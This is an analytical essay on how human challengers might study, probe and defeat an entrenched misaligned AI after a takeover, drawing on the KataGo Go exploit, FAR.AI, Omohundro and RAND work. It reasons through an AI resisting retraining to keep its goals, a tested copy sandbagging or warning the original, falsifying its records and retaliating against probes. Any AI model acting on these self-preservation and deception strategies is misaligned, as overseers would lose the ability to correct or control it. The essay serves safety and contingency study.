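Learning from attacks also gives the attacker some control over what the target learns, a risk known as data poisoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example in which nobody intends harm. Suppose a model learns continuously from whether users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have good reasons, so the model gradually refuses less often. A challenger could cause the same kind of drift on purpose by supplying many harmless cases that resemble the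 one it plans to use.

The AI could reduce that risk by adding a rule or a memory instead of changing its weights. This is quick, and the AI can delete the addition if it turns out to be wrong. But a rule helps only if the system recognises when to apply it. "Capture the stones inside the loop first" would be a good rule for KataGo, but KataGo would need some way to detect the loop.

The relevant test would let a target change after every loss, count an adversary's wins before a repair held, and then measure how long the adversary took to find its next exploit. Tseng and colleagues proposed defences of this kind for Go but did not test them.

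### Using several different systems

An entrenched AI that ran ten copies of one network would have the same weaknesses in all of them. Ten unrelated systems might be safer, depending on how many of them a challenger would have to defeat. Suppose a particular exploit has a 10% chance of working on any given network. It would then have a 10% chance of working on all ten copies. If the chances were independent across ten unrelated systems, the exploit would have about a 65% chance of working on at least one of them, but only a one in ten billion chance of working on all ten.

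| The challenger has to defeat | Chance against ten identical copies | Chance against ten unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 10% | 65% |
| At least six of the ten | 10% | About 1 in 6,800 |

Variety among an AI's systems protects it if they decide by majority vote, but makes it more vulnerable if each system controls something vital by itself, since the challenger can then attack whichever one is weakest.

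Real systems would fall somewhere between the two columns because they share methods and training data. The trained Go adversary usually failed against a different program, but Pelrine, who understood the plan behind the attack, had much less trouble when the program changed. Variety would therefore protect the AI better against a narrowly fitted exploit than against one based on a general idea.

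The Go programs all shared a training method, though. FAR.AI's essay proposes looking for similar exploits in systems trained by other methods, such as DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at the level of a human expert. If exploits rarely carried over between methods, an entrenched AI could protect itself by using systems trained by several methods. It would still need to make sure that all the systems served its goals, which might be the hardest part.

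### Retraining could change its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) centrally claims that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. A chess-playing AI that switched to draughts would win fewer games of chess, so the switch would be a mistake by its present standards. The same holds for nearly any goal. In his talk, Omohundro adds that a subtle change to an AI's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

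The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar argument, and the two together are sometimes known as the Omohundro–Bostrom theory. It concerns final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, but a system would readily change its intermediate aims when it learned something new. The theory is still about systems that nobody has built. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) looked for weaknesses in it from four directions, using analytic philosophy rather than experiments.

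The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that in today's networks, a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its skills. No barrier separates the two, so further learning can overwrite that tendency. If an entrenched AI had a similar design, retraining it to fix a blind spot could accidentally overwrite whatever made it pursue its goals.

The AI's own misalignment would also be evidence that training can go wrong. Its builders either tried to give it human aims and failed, or didn't try hard enough. An AI that knew this would have reason to doubt that it could do better, at least with the same methods.

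The risk also builds up over time. If each round of retraining had a 1% chance of changing the goals, the chance of at least one change in 100 rounds would be 63%. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 rounds, the AI would need a risk per round of about one in 100,000. It could start each round from the original weights, as the model in the self-editing experiment did, so that small shifts did not add up. But every new version would then have to relearn all the earlier repairs.

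This gives the AI a reason not to retrain but does not rule retraining out. Suppose the AI considers losing its goals and losing its power equally bad. If retraining had a 1% chance of changing its goals and cut its chance of defeat from 5% to 1%, the AI would gain by retraining. If its chance of defeat were already only 0.5%, it would do better not to retrain. An entrenched AI would therefore be most likely to keep its weights fixed while it saw no serious threat, and a failed open attack by a challenger could lead it to retrain.

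Omohundro also describes three exceptions in which an AI would change its goals on purpose. Two rather obscure ones involve a goal that refers to its own stored description and an AI that deletes part of its goals to save storage space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, matters more in a conflict. An AI might add a goal of taking revenge on anyone who harmed it, even at a cost to itself, and let its enemies know. This could deter a challenger that expected to survive a failed attack.

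Experiments could measure how strong this restraint would be. Researchers could give a model a known goal, retrain it against an adversary and check whether the goal had shifted, then repeat this many times. They could also tell the model in advance that retraining might change its goal and see whether it tried to avoid the training. Even a clear result for present models might not hold for a much more capable system that understood its own weights.

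### Changing without retraining

Omohundro does not think people could keep an AI from modifying itself by building a barrier, such as an aversion to editing its own code. He suggests that the AI could create other agents to do what it could not do itself, or add a layer on top of its code and change only that layer.

An AI that avoided retraining to protect its goals could use the same methods. It could keep its original weights and put everything it learned into memory, filters and newly trained helpers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, goes further and predicts that autonomous systems will eventually want to redesign themselves completely.

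However, the helpers would need supervision, because training could give them the wrong goals too. The AI would naturally choose the original network as their supervisor, since it trusts that network's goals. If it trained the helpers to win the original network's approval, they would have the same advantages over that network that KataGo's adversary had over KataGo. FAR.AI's essay argues that human developers face this problem when they use one AI system to judge another, because the system in training may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing what the judge is supposed to reward. A judge that kept learning could correct some of these errors, but the entrenched AI would deliberately keep its judge fixed.

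An outside challenger might never interact with that judge directly. It could still benefit if the helpers had learned to evade the judge, or if the challenger could produce a helper that the judge would approve.

### Do fixed goals mean fixed tactics?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could keep the same values in force for very long periods. Digital storage can hold complex values, error correction can keep the record accurate, and copies in many places can survive local disasters. Institutions built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

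Error correction makes it plausible that an AI could stay fixed for long periods. Suppose an AI stores three copies of every digit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the AI restores the digit that at least two copies agree on, the chance of an error in that digit falls to about three in a million. More copies reduce it further, and frequent checks stop errors from accumulating.

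This procedure protects the record from random damage, but it also preserves any mistake in the original. If the AI's goals are stored in a separate file, it can copy that file indefinitely while changing everything else. If the goals are spread through the same weights as its skills and blind spots, it can preserve them exactly only by preserving the blind spots too.

A system can change its tactics while its goal stays fixed. KataGo's aim was always to win games of Go, but its developers released a series of networks that each played differently. A no-regret learner likewise keeps changing its choices in pursuit of the same payoff.

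The argument for a frozen target therefore also needs to assume that the AI's goals and tactics are too closely connected to change separately, and that the AI cannot check whether a new version still has the old goals. Both assumptions seem plausible for a system built like today's language models. They are much less plausible for an AI that has had decades to redesign itself, since a separate record of its goals would be among the most useful things it could create. Progress in reading goals directly from a network's weights would be strong evidence against the second assumption.

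Finnveden and colleagues' argument for stability covers decay and accident but excludes intelligent action, such as a challenger's. An AI whose tactics never changed could survive any number of storage failures and still lose to an opponent who had time to study it.

### Would it ever become robust?

FAR.AI's essay considers whether AI systems could become so robust that exploits no longer mattered. It counts the problem as solved when nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. This standard would allow a trick that permanently won an attacker 10% more resources in a trade. It would also allow one that temporarily diverted most of the AI's resources, provided that it did no lasting harm and attackers eventually ran out of such tricks. For an entrenched AI, losing power for good would count as a catastrophe.

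The essay gives subjective probabilities for when this might happen relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

| Robustness solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

An AI that can improve itself might repair its own flaws, so FAR.AI is less worried about a well-intentioned system with weaknesses. The same ability would also help a misaligned system. FAR.AI also expects far more money and automated research to go into robustness once much of the economy depends on AI.

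The essay's main precedent for success is cryptography. For a long time, codebreakers defeated each new cipher. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood constant scrutiny since then. The comparison is weak because adding one binary digit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the defender, and nobody knows of a similar adjustment for neural networks. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but every extra visit required more computation from the defender.

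FAR.AI thinks AI systems may never become robust, because progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders. Systems built in 2040 would probably resist attacks from 2020 but might still fall to attacks from 2040. General intelligence doesn't guarantee robustness either. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, yet people still sometimes lose their money or their lives to cults.

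The probabilities are guesses from 2023 about what is technically possible, not about what one particular AI would do. The estimated chance of an eventual solution is 65%, but an entrenched AI might refuse to adopt one that required retraining. It would also be vulnerable until the solution arrived, so an early challenger would have better prospects than a late one.

FAR.AI suggests measuring how robustness changes as systems become larger and more capable. If robustness rises more slowly than ability, the gap between how well systems usually perform and how badly an attacker can make them perform will grow as they become more capable. If it rises faster, the gap will eventually close. We would learn more about an entrenched AI from such measurements than from further attacks on a single Go program, provided that the attackers became stronger along with the targets.

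An entrenched AI might also survive without being robust. FAR.AI considers an outcome in which a single system has such a large lead that it can defend itself against every less capable attacker. It would still have weaknesses, but it could prevent anyone from building a system good enough to find them.

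## Could a challenger study an entrenched AI and practise against it?

The Go attackers found KataGo's weaknesses in private, on their own copy of the program. The people building a challenger might also have a copy of the entrenched AI, or they might have only a related system, records of its behaviour, or nothing up to date. How much the challenger could practise before the AI knew about it would depend on what they had.

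### With the AI's weights

The AI's developers would be best placed to study it and practise against it if they still had its weights or those of an earlier version. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, imagines a model called LLM-X that flees its developers and becomes a network of rogue agents. Software usually escapes by copying itself, so the developers would presumably still have the original. The post argues that a model would flee like this only if it could not be sure of passing its goals on to a successor, and so thought designing one was too risky. Such a model might keep using the same weights its developers had.

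With those weights, the challenger could practise as the Go adversary did, running many copies at once, resetting them after every failure and starting against weakened versions. The builders could also inspect the network. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose, who also worked on the Go attack, calls neural networks white boxes because anyone who holds one can read and change all of it with almost no effort. The main tool, backpropagation, calculates how to change each weight to improve the network's performance on a chosen measure. The same calculation can show which changes to an input would push the network towards a mistake. Belrose's argument is about training AI systems to behave well, and these methods would help a challenger only while humans had the weights.

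A copy of the network would still lack the original's memories, instructions, tools and surrounding systems, and the builders would have to guess at these. Running the copy would also be dangerous. KataGo played its practice games like any others, but a copy of a misaligned AI would share the original's goals. If it recognised that it was being tested, it could hide its abilities, lose on purpose or try to warn the original.

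If the AI had changed since the builders got their copy, a finished exploit might be useless. Retraining KataGo almost completely stopped the original cyclic adversary. The adversary recovered by practising against retrained networks, which builders with only an old copy would not have. The general idea of attacking with a loop lasted much longer, and some version of it beat networks from 2022, 2023 and 2024. An older version's weights might therefore show the builders where to look, even if the AI had repaired the exact weakness they found.

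### With a relative of the AI

Builders without the weights could train a system by similar methods or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between two closed models, GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

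Four months is probably a low estimate for a conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities, which a challenger would probably need, at six to seven months as of October 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be seven or eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its open model R1. It adds that the index gives an incomplete picture because it tests coding with simpler software than the models were trained to use.

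All these figures come from a market in which several companies compete and some publish their models' weights. After a takeover, the AI could stop companies from publishing weights, seize the chips needed for large training runs and keep its own improvements secret. It could also refuse to answer the kind of questions that, according to Anthropic, some developers have used to copy the skills of Anthropic's models.

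People could still keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the AI. A model four months behind at the time of the takeover would be 28 months behind two years later if the AI kept improving at the old pace and nobody outside built anything better. If the AI's research went ten times as fast, the gap would equal more than 20 years of progress at the old pace.

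A lag in ability is also a poor guide to whether two systems share a blind spot. The Go programs that shared the loop weakness had learned by similar methods, so a relative would be most useful if it had been trained like the AI, even if it was much less capable. The builders could improve their chances by collecting several relatives and keeping one back for testing. If an exploit failed against that one but beat the practice systems, it would probably be too specific to them. The pass adversary's falling win rate against an earlier KataGo network was a sign of this.

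People already use something like this method on each other. In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, one participant argued that people have always had plenty of incentive to find tricks that work on other people, yet nobody seems to have one as dependable as the Go exploit. Another replied that con artists, shoplifters and cult recruiters know many ways to nudge people into predictable mistakes. Both observations fit an attacker who practises on similar targets. A con artist can't reset a victim but can try the same story on someone else, and the stories worth keeping work on some people some of the time.

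A challenger that had practised on related systems would probably have exploits of this kind, which are general and unreliable. If the entrenched AI had since redesigned itself using methods unknown to outsiders, it might no longer even resemble those systems.

### With only records of its behaviour

The builders might have no similar system, only records of what the AI had done, such as its messages, its decisions and their results. They could look for habits in these records, forming a theory from one part and testing it on another. The records would have one advantage over the weights, because they would show the whole AI at work, with its memory and tools.

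However, the builders could not test what the AI would have done in a situation that never came up. One participant in the discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimates that a notable loop occurs only every few years in top professional Go. Someone studying only those games would have had little reason to think about loops. An entrenched AI would also have some control over the records and could leave out or falsify the revealing ones.

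If the AI had changed, old records would mislead the builders until they noticed the change. A large change would be easy to spot. Suppose the AI used to respond to a certain event 90% of the time and now does so half the time. The chance that it would respond in at least nine of the next ten cases is only about 1%. But detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take a few hundred cases, and an exploit might depend on a difference that small.

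### With nothing current

Builders with nothing current to study would still know how people trained AI before the takeover, and roughly what such systems need to run. They could not usefully practise against the target, but they could rehearse their own part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played a committee of senior US officials deciding how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Exercises like this can show people which decisions they are unprepared for, but they cannot reveal a real AI's blind spots, because people have to invent its behaviour.

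A change in the AI would do little to disrupt these builders' plans, which would not depend on its habits. Its need for electricity, chips and communications would probably change more slowly than its tactics. But an attack on its power supply wouldn't rely on the AI making a mistake, so it would be closer to a contest of strength than to an exploit, and the challenger would start at a disadvantage.

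### Probing the real AI

Sooner or later, the challenger would have to find out how the real AI reacts through live probes, such as sending an unusual request or disturbing a minor supplier and watching the response. If the AI has an independent 0.1% chance of noticing each probe, the chance that it notices none of $n$ probes is $0.999^n$, which is about 37% for 1,000 probes and 0.005% for 10,000.

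| Chance of noticing each probe | None noticed after 100 probes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A challenger could therefore probe the AI on the scale of the cyclic adversary's million or so practice games only if the AI almost never noticed a probe. Even much smaller projects would be risky. If the AI had a 0.1% chance of noticing each probe, there would be a one in three chance that it noticed at least one of the 400 or so needed to measure a single habit to within five percentage points.

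Private practice would improve these odds by making each probe more likely to succeed. Suppose a probe has a chance $f$ of revealing a usable weakness and a chance $d$ of being the one the AI notices, and that the project ends when it does. The chance of finding a weakness first is

$$\frac{f}{f+d}$$

At the same detection rate, probing can be hopeless or quite safe, depending on how much the challenger already knows. With $d$ at 0.1%, a challenger that searches blindly, with $f$ at one in a million, has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding before it is detected. If practice on a good copy has given it ideas that each work one time in a hundred, the chance is 91%.

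### What a noticed probe costs

The AI's mildest response would be to fix the weakness being tested, and perhaps similar ones. The challenger would then have to find another. In Go, finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to beat them, so if that ratio carried over, each fix would hurt the challenger more than the AI.

The AI could also retaliate, either to destroy the challenger or to scare others out of trying. Or it could quietly end the project by taking the builders' computers or money. Even if it did nothing visible, once it learned from a probe which behaviour the challenger was studying, it could deliberately give misleading responses, and the challenger would then practise against a false picture.

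Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of success today, and one more probe would raise this to 50%. If a noticed probe ends the project, the probe is worth making as long as the chance of detection is below 40%, because a 60% chance of going unnoticed times a 50% chance of success is 30%. Now suppose three other groups have separate plans, each with a 30% chance, that one success is enough, and that retaliation would end all four plans. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 76% without the probe. With it, the chance is 83% if the AI doesn't notice and zero if it does, so the probe is worth making only if the chance of detection is below about 8%. Each group would bear only part of the harm from its own mistakes, so uncoordinated groups would be likely to probe too much.

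### Why the probes are not independent

The 37% and 0.005% figures are correct only if each probe carries the same risk whatever happened before. That is unlikely to be true of a real AI, so the figures could be too high or too low.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI monitors the channel the challenger uses, in which case it notices 1% of probes, and a 90% chance that it doesn't monitor the channel at all. The average risk for a first probe is still 0.1%, but the chance of going unnoticed is about 90% after both 1,000 and 10,000 probes, because extra probes add no risk if the channel is unmonitored.

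A stateful defence has the opposite effect, because earlier probes make later ones look more suspicious. Suppose the risk of detection is 0.001% for the first probe and rises by 0.001 percentage points with each further probe, reaching 0.1% at the hundredth. The chance of getting through 1,000 probes unnoticed is then about 0.7%, compared with 37% if the risk were 0.1% for every probe.

After a long run without any reaction, the challenger would not know whether nobody was watching or the AI had noticed early and was collecting evidence.

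### No accurate simulator

Even with a perfect copy of the AI, a challenger could not simulate the contest as accurately as a game of Go, where the rules determine exactly what happens after each move. A contest over institutions and infrastructure also depends on officials, companies, supply chains and crowds. Nobody has an accurate simulator for these, so the challenger would have to act in the real world to learn how they respond.

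RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures that the United States might take alone. One is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics an AI runs on. If one explosion covers 100,000 square kilometres with a strong enough pulse, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. The damage is harder to predict, because a windowless metal-clad building cuts the field inside it tenfold, and because damage also depends on wiring, surge protection and whether devices are switched on. Vermeer thinks the effects are probably unknowable without setting off a real pulse.

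Another measure is to shut down the domain name system, the internet's address book. Its 13 root servers are run by twelve organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer estimates that most look-ups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. But a capable AI might not need look-ups, because it could use numerical addresses directly. The outcome would depend on how the AI adapted, which the planners would also have to guess.

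Small errors in estimating each step's chance of success compound over a long plan. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 35% chance. If the real figure for each step is 80%, the plan's chance is 11%.

Practising in an inaccurate simulator could even be harmful, because an adversary learns to use any feature that helps it win, including the simulator's mistakes. The pass attack, for example, depended on a detail of computer scoring. If the attackers had trained their adversary under computer scoring for a match under ordinary human scoring, it would have learned a strategy that won in training and failed in the match.

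Some parts of the contest, such as breaking into software, would be much easier to rehearse, because a copy of a program behaves like the original. The effects outside the program would still be hard to predict. The Morris worm in 1988 and NotPetya in 2017 both spread much further than their creators seem to have expected.

### The entrenched AI studies the challenger

The entrenched AI could also have any of the four levels of access to the challenger, and its access would often be better than the challenger's access to it. If the challenger's builders started from an open-weight model, the AI could download the same model and practise against it before the challenger was finished. If they trained the challenger on hardware or networks that the AI monitored, the AI might get the challenger's own weights.

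The challenger would probably also change less than the entrenched AI. Careful builders would want to test whether it pursued human aims, and the results would apply only to the version they had tested. This would give them a strong reason not to let it change afterwards, which would make it easier to attack. Changing it shortly before use would make the entrenched AI's practice against it less useful, but would also mean using a system whose aims were untested.

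Differences in computing power would matter as well. Training the cyclic adversary took roughly a tenth of the compute used to train KataGo. If that ratio held more widely, and the entrenched AI had been trained with 100 times as much compute as the challenger, the AI could train an adversary against the challenger using 0.1% of its own training compute. The challenger's builders would need ten times the compute they had used to train the challenger to produce an adversary against the AI. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds outside Go, but the imbalance would remain unless attacking larger systems took a much smaller fraction of their training compute.

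Vermeer's third measure is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A kill switch would let people remove the vermin later, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats it as optional. The other tool, a hunter/killer AI, would seek out the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to be strong enough to win and still remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that this may be impossible.

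The AI could study the builders too. It would have a huge record of how people negotiate, panic and trust one another, and people cannot change these habits quickly.

### What might favour the challenger

Vermeer suggests that a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. This advantage could exist soon after an escape, but an entrenched AI would probably control data centres of its own.

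Even a weaker challenger could choose when to attack, while the AI would have to be ready all the time. Suppose the AI is vulnerable 1% of the time, for example while it moves to new hardware. An attack at a random moment would have a 1% chance of catching it then. If the challenger could recognise every vulnerable moment, and mistook only 5% of other moments for vulnerable ones, attacking when the AI seemed vulnerable would raise that chance to about 17%. Waiting would also carry a risk, since the AI might improve in the meantime.

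The AI would also have to act to hold power. It would keep making decisions about whatever it ran, from power stations to police forces, and the people affected could see them. Watching these decisions would be much less risky than probing the AI, because the challenger wouldn't have to provoke it. The AI could hide its habits by varying its behaviour at random, as Libratus varied its bets, but this would make some of its decisions worse.

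Finally, one success might be enough. A target that learns from its losses can recover over many rounds, but not if the first loss removes it. If each of 20 challengers had a 5% chance, and no failure changed the others' chances, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, retaliation or a repair after a failure would probably reduce the remaining challengers' chances. The success would also have to last, and Vermeer warns that a rogue AI might come back from backups, or carry on through shielded robots, after an attack that had also crippled people's own infrastructure.

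### Who finds the Go results hopeful

One participant in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* hoped an AI's weaknesses could serve as a last line of defence. Others found hope in how slowly the programs learned. One of them knew no way to protect an AI against such an attack except having it play many games against the adversary, and someone could then find another adversary. A second was very cautious about applying the result to other AI systems, but saw a pattern that might be common. In this participant's view, the program had learned something that usually works without really understanding it, and unlike a person, it could not work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

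If an entrenched AI had the same limitation, a challenger could survive failed attempts and repeat successful ones. But the program with this limitation had no memory of its games. Models with external memory already turn their mistakes into written rules, and an AI able to seize power would presumably do this better.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recounts the initial assumptions that the adversary must be a very strong Go player and that no human could copy what it did. Both were wrong. This supports the hopeful reading on one point, because an exploit that takes enormous computing power to find may be easy to carry out. The builders would need that power only once, provided the AI did not change and they had something to search on.

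Others reject the analogy because the Go attack relied on a near-perfect copy of its target and unlimited practice. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says very capable AI will probably be exploitable, but treats this mainly as a danger because many current alignment proposals would then fail. Those proposals presumably include whatever method the builders used to give the challenger human aims.

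Belrose is less worried about this. She considers an AI aligned if it is trying hard to do what its operators want, even if someone can fool it, since even the best people can be manipulated. She also thinks that too much training against manipulation could lead an AI to see its operators as adversaries. Her view seems reasonable for an assistant in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for a challenger, whose opponent would be trying to fool it.

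She also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the real danger of advanced AI comes from having to "get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". She answers that if progress is gradual, each system is only slightly stronger than the last, and people can use well-tested AIs to help align the next one. An attack on an entrenched AI would come after that process had failed, and might well be a single critical try. Vermeer, who writes about emergency planning, thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other measures he considers, but calls them highly speculative. He puts most weight on preventing a crisis and planning for one in advance.

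### The conditions a challenger would have

The table sets each case against the four conditions of the Go attack, which appears in the first row for comparison.

| Case | Frozen target | Access to responses | Practice without penalty | Small, fixed set of legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on KataGo | Yes | Network output for any position | About a million games | Yes, at most 362 |
| Humans have the AI's current weights | Yes, until the AI changes | Any input, and the weights themselves | Yes, but running a copy is dangerous | No |
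| Humans have an ancestor's weights | The ancestor only | Any input, but some answers are out of date | Yes, against the ancestor | No |
| Humans have a relative | The relative only | The relative's responses | Yes, against the relative | No |
| Humans have only records | Unknown | Past responses, possibly selected by the AI | No | No |
| Humans have nothing current | Unknown | None | No | No |
| Challenger probes the real AI | Only if it notices nothing and has no other reason to change | Real responses, possibly misleading | No | No |
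| Entrenched AI studies the challenger | Probably, if the builders freeze it after testing | Possibly complete | Yes, if it has the weights or the parent model | No, but it may be able to restrict the challenger's options |
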